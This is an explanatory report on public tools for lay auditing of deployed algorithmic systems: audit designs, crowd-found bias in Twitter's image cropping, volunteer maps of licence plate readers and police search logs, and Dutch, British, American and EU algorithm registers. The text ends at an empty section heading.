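# Tools that let ordinary people test the AI systems deployed around them

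## What ordinary people can learn about an AI system from outside

Companies and public bodies use AI systems to sort job applications, set credit limits, choose the posts in a feed and match faces on camera footage. The people affected seldom see how these systems work, and may not know that one is in use. Public tools now let them learn a good deal about these systems without technical training. Some are maps and lists that show where systems operate. Others let people try test cases or compare their own results with those of thousands of strangers.

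A deployed AI system is one in use on people, such as the software that ranks someone's feed, rather than a prototype that only its engineers have tried. At the core of the system is a trained program called a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies the word "deploys" to any company that makes a system available for use, even one that trained no model of its own, so a bank that puts a rented chatbot on its website deploys it. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the paper sets the cutoff at a year behind the best. The newest model behind a popular chatbot app normally qualifies, but a spam filter does not because it does only one task.

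A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a list of school maths problems with an answer key. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) notes that most benchmarks for generative AI score one question and one answer at a time, so they miss failures that appear only later in a conversation. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail in order to find its faults. A customer does this on a small scale by trying to talk an airline's chatbot into promising a refund that the airline does not offer. Specialists do it for a living, but *Reality Check* also describes a public form, in which people with no practice in attacking software look for failures that specialists may not think of, for instance in another language or culture.

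In an expert evaluation, a developer's staff, contracted specialists, academics or government institutes test a system in these ways. A lay tester is someone who tests an AI system without professional training in AI or auditing.

An audit is a systematic test of a system's behaviour against a stated standard. For example, someone might send a lender's website pairs of applications that differ only in the postcode, and check the answers against a rule that postcodes must not matter. This broad sense of the word comes from research on discrimination, and it fits lay testing. Brundage and colleagues reserve the term "frontier AI auditing" for a much more demanding process that no member of the public could carry out, in which independent experts with deep access to confidential information examine a developer.

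Lay testers have black-box access, which means they can give a system inputs and see its outputs, but cannot see its code, its training data or its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour). Anyone who types a question into a chatbot has black-box access to it. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) describes the access that different groups typically get. A company's own teams see everything, and regulators and trusted outside auditors see part or all of it. Independent researchers, civil society groups and ordinary users have black-box access. So although a university lab has more training, time and computing power than a lay tester, it often has no more access to the system.

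Brundage and colleagues point out that developers may keep some systems for internal use, or offer versions with fewer safeguards only to selected customers. Tests of the public product reveal little about either.

### Four questions and the tools that answer them

Someone who suspects that an AI system affects them can ask four questions about it. They can answer the first two from documents but need tests for the other two.

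| Question | Tools that can answer it | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Where is a system in use? | Camera maps; algorithm registers (public lists of the algorithms an organisation uses) | Looks up a street or a public body |
| What is it meant to do? | Algorithm registers; requests for documents | Reads the entry and asks for what is missing |
| What does it do in my case? | Simulators (pages where a visitor changes inputs and sees a model's output change); guided chatbot testing | Changes one detail at a time and compares |
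| What does it do across many people? | Invented accounts; pooled reports; data donation (people handing over records of what a system showed or did to them) | Compares results between accounts or people |

A system's official purpose can be true but leave out something important. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes SABRE, the flight-booking system that American Airlines launched in 1960 and that travel agents across the United States came to use. SABRE did find flights, as intended, but the airline's staff had learned that agents tended to pick the first flight on the screen, so they adjusted the ranking to favour American's own. Agents and competitors noticed that the top result was often longer and more expensive than the alternatives. The airline's president told Congress that American had built the system in order to display its own flights preferentially.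 In 1984 a federal regulator ordered operators of booking systems to disclose their ranking criteria, and the weight of each, to anyone who asked, an early measure similar to today's algorithm registers.

Testers tend to go wrong when they generalize from their own case to many people. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) lists the complaint of a technology entrepreneur whose Apple Card came with a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although she had the higher credit score and the couple filed joint tax returns. The difference is striking, but one couple's results cannot establish how the system treats women in general.

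A single case can be enough to show that a system is at fault. When Google Photos labelled a programmer's Black friends as "gorillas", nobody needed to know how often it happened, because it should never happen. Shen and colleagues call this an instance-based audit. Other faults can only be shown by comparing many cases. The researcher Latanya Sweeney searched for her own name on Google and saw an advertisement linking it to an arrest record. To find out whether the advertising system discriminated, she had to search for many names and compare the results for Black-sounding names with those for other names.

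### Five ways to audit a platform

Economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed this kind of comparison, called an audit study, in the 1970s to detect racial discrimination in housing. To test for discrimination in hiring, researchers send employers equivalent résumés with randomly assigned names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". If the "Emily" résumés get more replies, the name is the likely reason. Sandvig and colleagues distinguished five designs for applying the method to online platforms.

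The first is the code audit, in which researchers obtain the algorithm and read it. Sandvig and colleagues thought it unlikely to work. Companies guard their code as a trade secret, and publishing it would help spammers as much as critics. Reddit, the discussion site, made its code public but held back the part that protects its voting from manipulation. Discrimination also can't be traced to a single line of code, because what a complex system does depends on the data it receives. Expert programmers have publicly disagreed about what Reddit's published ranking code does. A lay tester needs technical help to carry out a code audit, and the owner has to hand over the code.

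A non-invasive user audit asks people what a platform showed them, by survey or by collecting their searches and results. A tenants' association could run one with a questionnaire. However, people misremember, and the sample may leave out the group that the platform treats badly. Screenshots and browser add-ons reduce the reliance on memory, but the group may want a programmer's help with them. Even perfect records don't establish why people got different results. For example, if poorer users get worse search results, they may have searched for different things.

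In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated queries and saves what comes back. A journalist at *The Atlantic* used this approach to count the 76,897 film micro-genres in Netflix's recommendation system. One person can type a few dozen queries by hand, but a larger audit requires programming. Sandvig and colleagues warned in 2014 that scraping could breach a platform's terms of service and the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the US law against unauthorised access to computers.

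The sock-puppet audit uses invented accounts, usually automated, to see what a platform shows different kinds of user. Because the tester decides how the accounts differ, it gives firmer evidence about causes than a survey can. It can also cover subjects that real people may not want to discuss, such as poverty or HIV status. It carries the same legal risks as scraping, plus the risk of giving the platform false data. Anyone can open two accounts and compare them, but Sandvig and colleagues doubted that tests by hand would produce enough data, and a full audit needs technical help.

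Sandvig and colleagues considered the remaining design, the crowdsourced audit, the most promising. Real people, paid or volunteer, carry out set tasks and report what they see. This suits a group of lay testers well if somebody designs the tasks, and people are less likely than bots to break the rules. Sandvig and colleagues identified a forerunner in BiddingForTravel, a website for customers of Priceline, which let travellers name their own price for a hotel room. Members posted their bids and whether Priceline had accepted them. After comparing results, some alleged that the "average bid" Priceline displayed as guidance was probably false.

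The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later adapted the list for regulators. Its version keeps all five designs in some form and adds the API audit, which queries a platform through the channel it provides for other programs. This audit also requires some coding.

Chatbots are harder to test with these designs. A search engine or recommendation feed selects from existing items, so a tester can repeat a query and expect roughly comparable results. A chatbot composes a new answer each time, and may adapt its tone and assumptions to what it has stored about the user. Cha (2026) argues in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* that audits with blank accounts and one-off prompts can miss harms that build up over weeks of use. This is a position paper with no new measurements, but its reasoning suggests that a lay tester with a long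 chat history may be the only one who can see the problem, and will have a hard time getting anyone else to reproduce it.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

All five designs assume that somebody sets out to run a test. Shen and colleagues coined the term "everyday algorithm auditing" for a less planned process, in which people detect and investigate a system's harmful behaviour during ordinary use. They divide the process into four phases: someone comes across odd behaviour, that person tells others, the group forms and tests guesses about it, and the group presses for a remedy. Real cases may stop early or return to an earlier phase.

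Their best-known case began in September 2020, when Colin Madland, a researcher, wanted to show Twitter users that the video-call service Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. He posted a wide screenshot of the two of them side by side. Twitter automatically cropped wide pictures to make previews, and the preview showed only Madland, the lighter-skinned of the two. He flipped the picture, in case position was the reason, and posted it again, but the preview still showed him.

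Other users then ran their own tests. One put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and McConnell appeared in the preview whichever end he was on. McConnell's tie was red and Obama's was blue, so testers swapped the ties in case the colour mattered, and the preview still showed McConnell. People also varied the background, the contrast and the number of faces, and tried cartoon characters and dogs. These tests required no knowledge of the code, but they followed the logic of an experiment by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same. The sample wasn't a fair one, because users chose their own pictures and the striking results were the ones that spread.

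Twitter had tested its image cropping for bias before launch. *Transparency around image cropping and changes to come* (2020) reports that staff combined pairs of faces, including white and Black faces, ran 200 trials for each pairing of groups, and found no racial or gender bias. However, 200 tosses of a fair coin will routinely land three or four percentage points away from an even split, so the tests could easily have missed a small bias.

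Twitter's *Sharing learnings about our image cropping algorithm* (2021) reports a larger test. The algorithm deviated from parity, meaning an even chance of selecting each face, by 4% in favour of white people over Black people and by 7% in favour of white women over Black women. Users were right about the direction of the racial bias, though it was much smaller than the McConnell pictures suggested. Some users had reported that the algorithm preferred men, but the test found a deviation of 8% in favour of women. Others had seen it crop pictures to women's chests, but in the test only about three images in a hundred were cropped away from the head, and those crops centred on things like the number on a sports jersey.

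Twitter nevertheless concluded that people should decide how to crop their own pictures, and stopped cropping standard-sized photos on its phone apps. Public attention seems to have mattered as much as evidence. A user had raised the complaint about women's chests against the same algorithm in January 2019, but hardly anyone joined in and it had little effect.

Shen and colleagues argue from cases like this that everyday users can catch harms that expert audits miss. Auditors may lack the background to recognise a harm, or may not foresee how people will use a product. They cite a team that spent months looking for gender and racial bias in its image-captioning system, and learned only after launch that the system labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". The argument is plausible, but Shen and colleagues themselves describe their account as a set of "untested assumptions". Their 15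 cases came from a search for occasions when users had noticed a problem, so they cannot show how often users raise false alarms or how much experts catch before launch. Several of the people who started these cases, including Sweeney and Madland, were professional researchers. A follow-up by DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022), *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, collected 160 reports of suspected harmful behaviour from 23 everyday users, but did not compare them with an expert audit of the same systems.

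## Finding surveillance cameras with public maps

People who want to know which AI systems operate near them can start with street cameras. Volunteers in the United States have put a lot of work into mapping automated licence plate readers, cameras that photograph passing vehicles and convert their plate numbers into searchable text. Police forces, businesses and homeowners' associations use them. The largest maker is Flock Safety, based in Atlanta, and the best-known volunteer map is DeFlock.

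A plate reader photographs every passing car, unlike a speed camera, which takes a picture only when a driver breaks a rule. According to *The Plate Privacy Project*, a campaign page by the Institute for Justice, a law firm that is suing over the cameras, the device uploads each picture and its location within seconds. AI software on a server then extracts data about the car and stores it. The software uses computer vision, which means developers have trained it to find and identify things in images. According to SlashGear's *How Many Flock Cameras Are In The US?*, Flock's version also records dents, bumper stickers and roof racks, and customers can search the results in ordinary words, such as "red pickup truck with a dog in the bed". This lets police look for a car without knowing its plate.

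SlashGear describes a court case in which two Virginia residents learned that Flock's cameras had logged them 526 and 849 times in four months, or roughly four and seven times a day. Flock says it keeps data for 30 days unless local law or a special approval requires otherwise, and it plans to cut the standard period to seven days in January 2027.

### From a sighting to an entry

While moving from Washington state to Alabama in 2024, Will Freeman kept seeing black poles with a camera and a solar panel on top. He photographed one and searched for the image on Google, which led him to the website of Flock, a company whose license plate cameras he had been passing. He found dozens more within days and made a map of them, according to 404 Media's *The Open Source Project DeFlock Is Mapping License Plate Surveillance Cameras*. Freeman says openly that he wants the cameras removed, or at least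 better controlled.

DeFlock stores its data in OpenStreetMap, a free world map that anyone can edit, rather than in its own database. In *Why we use OpenStreetMap*, Freeman explains that hobbyists had already mapped thousands of license plate readers there, and that its volunteers watch for vandalism and undo it. The data would also survive if somebody forced the DeFlock site to close.

Anyone can look up a street by opening the map, zooming in until markers appear and tapping one for its details. Adding a camera takes a free OpenStreetMap account and, in the phone app, the following steps from DeFlock's own guide:

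1. Stand in a safe public place with the camera in view and tap "New Node".
2. Drag the map until the pin sits exactly on the camera. Satellite pictures help with this.
3. Move the slider until the shaded cone on the map points the way the camera points.
4. Choose the profile for the camera's maker, and add the operator (a police department, say) if you know it.
5. Submit. The pin stays purple until the upload goes through, which can take more than an hour, and then turns blue.

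OpenStreetMap saves the result as a point with labels. One label marks the object as a plate reader, and others give its maker and its direction in degrees clockwise from north, so a camera facing due east gets 90. The direction is worth recording carefully because it can hint at a camera's purpose. In Huntsville, Alabama, Freeman's entries showed a ring of cameras around the city centre, all pointing outwards, which suggests that the police mainly wanted to record cars on their way in.

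Recognising a plate reader is harder than adding it to the map. Flock's solar-powered cameras are distinctive, but others are not. In the OpenStreetMap post *Flock Cameras and Other ALPRS*, Ralphia (2026), a volunteer in San Bernardino, California, asked for help identifying the maker of some "squat looking" cameras. An ordinary traffic camera can also run plate-reading software, and the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Tag:surveillance:type=ALPR* page warns that people have little chance of spotting this from the street. When another contributor asked how to be sure, an experienced mapper advised leaving the plate-reader label off in doubtful cases. If mappers follow that advice, the map will have fewer false entries but will omit some real readers.

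Other people can tap an entry to correct the camera's position, direction or maker, but nobody has to check the entry before it appears on the map. The guide describes blue pins as "confirmed", though a pin turns blue once OpenStreetMap accepts the upload, even if only one person has seen the camera.

Mappers can also undo each other's corrections. On the OpenStreetMap Wiki's *Talk:Tag:surveillance:type=ALPR* (2025) page, one mapper complained in October 2026 that they had deleted cameras that were plainly gone, and someone else had added them back from old street photographs. Another contributor recommended labeling such cameras "removed" or "destroyed", so that the entries stay visible as former cameras. DeFlock tells people in its guide to submit only what they can verify themselves, and not to use Google Street View.

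The map has grown fast. Shortly after it began in late 2024, it listed more than 5,600 cameras worldwide, including about 1,700 in the United States. *New Public Map Reveals Scope of America's License Plate Reader Network* (Brown, 2026) put the American figure at more than 117,000 in July 2026, and SlashGear gives DeFlock's count on 20 August as 133,607. On 9 September, Axios (2026) reported about 140,000 readers across the country, using data from another public map, Finding Flock.

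Much of this growth came from people mapping cameras that already existed. The OpenStreetMap Wiki's *DeFlock* page credits the app with bringing in thousands of new contributors and pushing OpenStreetMap's monthly active contributors to a record in mid-2026. The number of mapped cameras therefore doesn't measure how fast police forces were installing them.

### Maps made from images, documents and company records

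DeFlock relies on volunteers to map cameras, so a street with no cameras on the map may have none, or it may be a street that no volunteer has visited.

Amnesty International's Decode Surveillance NYC project, which began in 2021, avoided this problem. Volunteers around the world marked the cameras they saw in Google Street View pictures of New York's road junctions. Because Amnesty chose the junctions in advance and had several people label each one, a junction with no marks had at least been examined. The first results listed 15,280 cameras in Manhattan, Brooklyn and the Bronx. Amnesty was concerned about facial recognition, but a street picture cannot show whether the police run such software on a camera's footage. The pictures also go out of date, and the method misses cameras between junctions.

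The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, runs the Atlas of Surveillance with journalism students at the University of Nevada, Reno. Students and volunteers search news stories, contracts and government records for evidence that a police force uses a technology such as drones, plate readers or face recognition. An entry names the force and links to the evidence, but usually doesn't give the equipment's exact location. Because the Atlas relies on documents, it can include software that isn't visible from the street.

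In September 2026 security researcher Joshua Michael published a map of Flock's surveillance cameras, with locations taken from a copy of the company's data that he had saved in December 2025. *Flock Wants the Most Detailed Map of Its Surveillance Cameras Taken Offline* (Mazurov, 2026) reports that the map shows more than 170,000 cameras, although Flock had told the press that summer that it operated more than 120,000. The map also shows more than 130,000 other devices, including 27,000 sound detectors.

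Mazurov's outlet, *The Intercept*, visited six random locations in Arizona and found a Flock camera at every one. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the map is accurate. If only 60% of the pins were right, all six would still be right about one time in twenty. Visiting pins also can't reveal cameras that are missing from the map, only false entries.

### Estimating how many cameras a map misses

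To find out what a map is missing, somebody has to look for cameras without using it. Suppose a map lists 80 cameras in a town. Residents who haven't seen the map then walk the streets and find 50 cameras, 40 of which are on the map.

The map contained 40 of the 50 cameras that the walkers found, or 80%. If the map has the same share of all the cameras in town, then its 80 entries are 80% of the total:

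80 × 50 / 40 = 100

By this estimate, the town has about 100 cameras, of which about 20 are missing from the map. The walkers found 10 of those, which leaves about 10 that nobody has found. Biologists use the same method to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then count how many fish in the next catch have marks. With numbers this small, chance alone could put the true total anywhere between roughly 90 and 110.

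The method only works if the walkers are no more likely to find a mapped camera than an unmapped one. If they had looked at the map first, they would have walked straight to many of its cameras. Then perhaps 48 of their 50 finds would be on the map, and the estimate would be 80 × 50 / 48, or about 83, even though the town has 100 cameras.

Comparing two websites can go wrong in the same way. According to SlashGear, DeFlock listed 133,607 cameras on 20 August 2026, and another map, FlockHopper, listed 132,225. The similar totals are not good evidence that both maps are almost complete, because FlockHopper provides the route planning for DeFlock's app and the two probably draw on the same OpenStreetMap entries. If they do, comparing them can't show how many cameras both have missed.

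Even separate surveys undercount cameras if they both miss the same places. Suppose the town has another 30 cameras inside gated estates, where neither the mappers nor the walkers can go. The figures are still 80, 50 and 40, so the estimate is still 100, but the town has 130 cameras. A similar problem exists near the Mexican border, where EFF found that agencies had often disguised plate readers, so two street surveys could agree perfectly and still miss most of them.

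Old entries, by contrast, make the estimate too high. If 10 of the map's 80 pins mark cameras that a contractor took down last month, the walkers could not have found them. Without those pins, the estimate falls to 70 × 50 / 40, or about 88. A sensible group would check the pins that the walkers missed before calculating the estimate, and would agree in advance how close a sighting must be to a pin to count as the same camera.

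Michael's data allow a rough check on DeFlock as a whole, since Flock's records don't depend on where volunteers drive. In August, about 110,000 of DeFlock's cameras were made by Flock, around 90% of the 120,000 the company had announced but only about 65% of the 170,000 on Michael's map. The actual share may lie between these two figures. Michael's snapshot was eight months older than DeFlock's count, and *Flock Surveillance Map* lets visitors filter for devices that are only planned or already decommissioned. Comparing individual cameras in a few towns would give a better estimate than the national totals.

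### What police search logs add

A map shows where the cameras are, but the pictures go into a database that officers can search from anywhere. Flock's system logs these searches, and campaigners and journalists have obtained many of the logs through public-records requests.

EFF's *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network to Surveil Protesters* draws on more than 12 million searches by over 3,900 agencies between December 2024 and October 2025. Hundreds of these searches, fewer than one in 10,000, concerned protests, and a camera map would not have shown any of them. Officers also commonly searched thousands of networks across the country, even when they had no reason to think the car had left the area, so the police who use a camera may be far from the town that paid for it. In a case that raised concerns about people seeking reproductive healthcare, EFF found that one query reached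 more than 83,000 cameras.

Logs can also show on whose behalf officers search. Engadget's *Flock cameras track more than your license plate, and they're spreading fast* describes Denver records showing that local police had run more than 1,400 searches on behalf of ICE, the federal immigration agency.

Drivers can enter their plate on the website Have I Been Flocked to see whether it appears among recorded searches, instead of reading the logs themselves. A match means that somebody searched for that plate, and the driver can then ask the police force why. A plate with no match may still have been searched for, because the site can only find plates in logs that somebody has obtained, and a police force may black out the plates before releasing its log. A plate can also be photographed without anyone searching for it. The two Virginia residents were photographed hundreds of times, but this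 doesn't mean that any officer had looked for them.

A suspicious entry in a search log may have an innocent explanation. ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026) describes a review in which the sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, examined 758 searches and flagged 85. Some of the flagged searches later turned out to be part of homicide and stolen-car investigations. Other searches were clearly improper. An IT employee at the University of Georgia's police department made 85 unauthorised searches, some of them about a hit-and-run involving his wife. Fortune (2026) reports the arrest of a Florida officer who had looked up his estranged wife's car more than 700 times. A resident can spot repeated searches for the same plate in a log, but usually needs the case files to learn whether there was a good reason for them.

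### The case for the cameras, and the legal threats

Police value plate readers because they help find stolen cars and wanted people. Engadget credits Flock with helping to solve at least one murder and break up a smash-and-grab operation. A Flock spokesperson quoted in *Mapping Every Flock License Plate Reader Near US World Cup Stadiums* said the company knew of "a very small number of incidents of abuse". Flock also says its customers decide who may see their data. In a statement quoted in Blaze Media's *License plate readers or surveillance?*, the company said that it and its police partners were under "coordinated attack" and blamed activists who want to defund the police.

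Another objection to the maps is that they can help criminals. DeFlock's app can plan a route that avoids every mapped camera, and a car thief can use it as easily as a commuter who cares about privacy. Someone who wants to smash a camera can look up the nearest one. The locations were never secret, since the cameras stand in plain view beside public roads, but a national map saves criminals the trouble of looking for them. How often criminals use the maps this way is unknown.

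Less than a year after DeFlock launched, Flock sent Freeman a cease-and-desist letter accusing him of infringing its trademarks. Freeman called the claims "bogus" and suspected that Flock wanted to make the site harder to find. EFF's *Anti-Surveillance Mapmaker Refuses Flock Safety's Cease and Desist Demand* records that he refused to comply. If Flock had won a trademark dispute, DeFlock might have had to change its name, but the camera locations would have stayed in OpenStreetMap for anyone to use.

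Michael's map was easier to attack because he ran the site himself. Hughes (2026), in *Flock Forces Website Showing Camera Locations To Shut Down, Because 'Transparency Matters'*, reported in late September that the site had gone offline, although the Internet Archive had kept a copy. By 26 October it was back, and the privacy company Proton had put up its own version (TechRadar, *Proton is hosting a Flock map*) on servers in Switzerland (Tom's Hardware, *Proton hosts Flock map revealing over 300,000 cameras*). Both mapmakers' data survived because other people could hold copies.

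### Cancelled contracts

By 22 October 2026, the Institute for Justice (2026) had listed 284 local governments that had cancelled or declined to renew a plate reader contract since the start of 2025. The list leaves out places that only paused their cameras or switched to another supplier.

The stated reasons for the cancellations don't suggest that the maps caused them, though the maps spread over the same period. Among nearly 90 of the most recent entries, none mentions a map. Many cite residents' worries about privacy, or stories of police misuse elsewhere. Hewitt, Texas, had lost state funding, and Live Oak, Florida, acted after the state banned the cameras from land beside state roads. Ledyard, Connecticut, had suffered a data breach. Maries County, Missouri, ended its contract after Flock's staff missed a meeting. In Richmond, Virginia, the mayor said the system had become "less useful"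 after other local governments left it, so some cancellations may have led to others.

Organised groups also campaigned against the cameras. The ACLU, a civil-liberties group, lists places such as Santa Cruz and Mountain View in California where it worked with local coalitions before the cities ended their contracts. A map may well have helped campaigners like these, for example by showing a resident that there were six cameras on the way to work. But to know how much it helped, researchers would have to compare similar towns that volunteers had mapped more or less thoroughly, or at least ask the residents who complained how they first heard about the cameras.

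Flock announced in December 2026 that it was cutting 391 jobs, about 28% of its staff, after growing more slowly than it had expected. It also promised a product to prevent misuse of its plate readers but didn't explain how the product would work.

### What a pin leaves out

A map pin doesn't show whether the camera is working. Two Wisconsin cities show why: Manitowoc had its cameras deactivated after deciding not to renew its contract, and Oconomowoc planned to cover its cameras with bags until someone removed them. A passer-by also can't always tell who is in charge of a camera. The city of Newburgh, New York, voted to end its Flock contract, but the neighbouring town of Newburgh still uses the cameras.

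The map also can't show how often a camera misreads a plate. A campaign page by Young Americans for Liberty describes a case from June 2026 in which a Flock camera wrongly identified a motoring journalist's plate as stolen, and four police vehicles boxed in the journalist and his wife in Plymouth, Minnesota. The case shows how serious one mistake can be, but working out an error rate would require knowing how many alerts the cameras had sent and how many were wrong. Even a small rate could matter. A camera that reads 10,000 plates a day and gets one in a thousand wrong will make ten mistakes a day.

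The map also doesn't show where the data go. Flock says it does not pass data from businesses or homeowners' associations to the police by default, but any customer can choose to share with the police or with ICE. Two cameras can look identical on the map even if one sends its records to a single police station and the other is open to thousands of agencies. The city of Hutto, Texas, ended its programme partly because its own rules did not bind the outside agencies that used its data. When a public body runs the camera, residents can ask to see its contract, sharing settings and search logs.

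## Looking up algorithms in public registers and requesting the rest

Volunteers can't photograph software that helps decide who gets a benefit, so residents depend on their city to tell them about it. Some governments list such software in an algorithm register. The Netherlands has a national register that anyone can search online.

### Reading a register entry

Amsterdam offers schemes for people on low incomes, such as free public transport for pensioners, and wants everyone who qualifies to use them. Since July 2022 its poverty department has used a system named DIAfragma to find these people. It combines files from several departments and sorts low-income residents, about 124,000 people, into "certain" and "uncertain" cases. The Algorithm Register's *DIAfragma* entry, which the city last changed in September 2025, has these main fields:

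| Field | What Amsterdam filled in | What a resident can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Status and start date | In use since July 2022 | Check whether the system was running when the city looked at their case |
| Goal and impact | Find people who qualify for low-income schemes and approach them | Ask why no letter came, or apply without waiting for one |
| Data | Income, family composition, date of birth, gender, bank account number and more | Check their own records for an old income or a missing child |
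| Human role | Random checks on "certain" cases; staff handle the short forms that "uncertain" cases send back | Ask which group they are in |
| Risks | Loading errors can leave out people who qualify | Ask how often this happens, since the entry has no figures |
| Legal basis | "Public interest or public authority" | Ask which article of which law |
| Impact assessment | An ethical guide and a data protection impact assessment | Ask for both documents |

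A data protection impact assessment describes how a system will use personal data, what could go wrong and how the organisation will limit the harm. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires one before any high-risk use of personal data begins. Amsterdam lists the assessment at the top of the DIAfragma entry as though it were complete, but explains further down that it is still a draft, although the system had been running for three years.

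The legal basis is equally vague. Chandni Bagchi of the digital-rights group Bits of Freedom obtained minutes of a city meeting about DIAfragma through a records request. *Naleving van de AVG omtrent algoritmen bij de tien grootste gemeenten* (Bagchi, 2025) quotes officials who were still looking for a legal basis and thought they were ahead of the legislation. They accepted some loss of privacy to help poor households. Residents may well agree, but nobody could learn from the register that the city had doubts about the legal basis.

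Other Amsterdam entries give more detail. The Algorithm Register's *Discharge advice tool* entry covers a machine-learning model that advises staff on requests for relief from municipal taxes. ("Discharge" is a machine translation, and the register carries a warning to expect errors in the English text.) The city names the supplier, the relevant law and the financial data the model uses. The model only recommends approvals, and staff assess all other requests in the usual way.

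Even this entry, which says Amsterdam checked the model for bias, gives neither the results nor an error rate. The only mistake it mentions is granting relief to someone who doesn't qualify. But applicants without a recommendation may have to send more documents and wait longer, so a group that the model overlooked more often would lose time. A resident could request the bias analysis to check whether this happens.

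The Algorithm Register's *Automated facial comparison in the RNI registration process*, from The Hague, is one of the less detailed entries. The software compares the face of a person at the counter with the photo in their identity document. The city labelled it high-risk but left the start date and the impact assessment blank. Other organisations list near-identical tools under "impactful algorithms" or "other algorithms", so someone who looks only at high-risk entries will miss them.

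The Algorithm Register's *Municipality of Amsterdam* page lists 55 entries that the city edited in September 2025, and 29 of them have a blank assessment field. A blank field matters little for software that locates lampposts, but the field is also blank for the city's own face scan.

### From two cities to a national register

Amsterdam and Helsinki were the first cities with public algorithm registers, which *How Amsterdam helped shape Algorithm Register's success* (2026), an article on the Dutch government site Digital Government, dates to 2019. The childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, then showed the harm automated systems could do without proper oversight. The Dutch national register opened in December 2022 and absorbed Amsterdam's in January 2025.

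On 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450 descriptions, up from 1,034 in July 2025, and 513 participating organisations. The interior ministry wants 1,600 descriptions by the end of 2026, and the register would roughly reach that number at its early 2026 pace. Some participants, including Maastricht and Dordrecht, have published nothing. Many entries describe fixed rules rather than AI. TNO (2025), a Dutch research organisation, could classify at least 105 of 670 registered algorithms as AI.

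Registration is voluntary. The Algorithm Register says that a legal duty to register is coming, as the government announced in 2022. But in a June 2025 note on the government's official publications site (Officiële Bekendmakingen, 2025), ministry officials warned that a legal duty would cause delay, cost a lot and require an expensive supervision system. The accompanying letter to parliament announced "mandatory self-regulation" instead.

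### Registers in Britain, the United States and the EU

British central government departments, and many of the public bodies attached to them, must publish a record of any algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions about people or interacts directly with the public. The requirement is government policy rather than a statute, and it does not bind local councils or police forces. Publication started slowly. In January 2025, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 records.

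In the United States, a 2020 presidential order and a 2022 act of Congress require federal agencies to list their uses of AI every year, though the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish theirs. The December 2024 list contained more than 1,700 uses. This total is not comparable with the Dutch one, because the American list covers only AI while the Dutch list includes simple calculation rules. The American list also leaves out cities and states, which run many of the systems that people encounter, such as the software in a local benefits office.

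The EU's AI Act provides for a database of high-risk systems, including those used in recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits. Companies that supply such a system must register it, and public authorities must register their use of it and include summaries of their impact assessments. Private users, such as banks, do not have to register. A loan applicant could therefore find out that a scoring product exists but not which banks use it. Entries on policing, migration and border control go into a section that the public cannot see.

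These duties were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that became law in July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027, so the database will contain little until then. The European Commission's original proposal would also have dropped the requirement to register systems that fall under a listed use but that their suppliers judge not to be high-risk. The member states restored the requirement in their negotiating text. Registration would let outsiders see that a supplier had exempted itself.

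From the same month, public bodies and private providers of public services must also examine how certain high-risk systems could affect people's fundamental rights before using them (Gemeente.nu, *FRIA voor AI-systemen komt eraan*, 2026).

### What ten Dutch cities left out

Bagchi compared the register with what the ten largest Dutch municipalities disclosed on request. She asked each city for the impact assessments and bias analyses of any welfare or law enforcement systems it had used since January 2022 to profile people by risk or look for fraud. The table also shows how many entries each city had in the register at the time of her study and in June 2026.

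| City | Entries, 2025 | Entries, June 2026 | Response to the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | 66 | 69 | Documents, three to four months late |
| Utrecht | 41 | 45 | Documents, three to four months late |
| The Hague | 37 | 43 | No documents after more than six months |
| Rotterdam | 18 | 28 | No reply; put some documents online after seven months |
| Groningen | 15 | 15 | Documents within weeks |
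| Tilburg | 13 | 13 | Had no impact assessments |
| Eindhoven | 2 | 6 | Reported no such systems |
| Almere | 1 | 15 | Reported no such systems |
| Breda | 0 | 2 | No documents after more than six months |
| Nijmegen | 0 | 4 | Documents on time |

A system may be in use even if it has no register entry. Breda had no entries, yet the investigative outlet Follow the Money had found in 2024 that the city combined data on residents of poor neighbourhoods to look for fraud and crime, and sent officials to people's homes based on that data. The city knew it had no legal basis for doing this. Rotterdam had registered 18 algorithms, while its own audit office had identified at least 60 advanced and possibly risky ones.

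Bagchi received usable documents on eleven systems from four cities. Seven were used to detect rule-breaking, and four to offer help with debts or finding work. Most were simple filters, such as one that picks out people whose savings exceed the limit for welfare. A person made the final decision in every case, although officials may trust a computer's suggestion more than they should. Bits of Freedom campaigns for compulsory registration, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but anyone can check the register counts.

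The gaps extend beyond these ten cities. *Netherlands* (Verboeket and van den Brink, 2026), a review of Dutch law on automated decisions, cites research by the national Court of Audit that found many government AI systems missing from the register. A third of the high-risk systems that public bodies reported to the court had not undergone an impact assessment.

Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reported in October that register entries were incomplete and that purchased algorithms in particular were being overlooked. In November, Gemeente.nu's *Meer dan helft gemeenten gebruikt gezichtsscans bij vaststellen identiteit* (2026) reported that more than half of municipalities automatically compare faces to establish people's identity. The national government had no overview of which municipalities followed the privacy rules.

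### Whether residents and officials benefit

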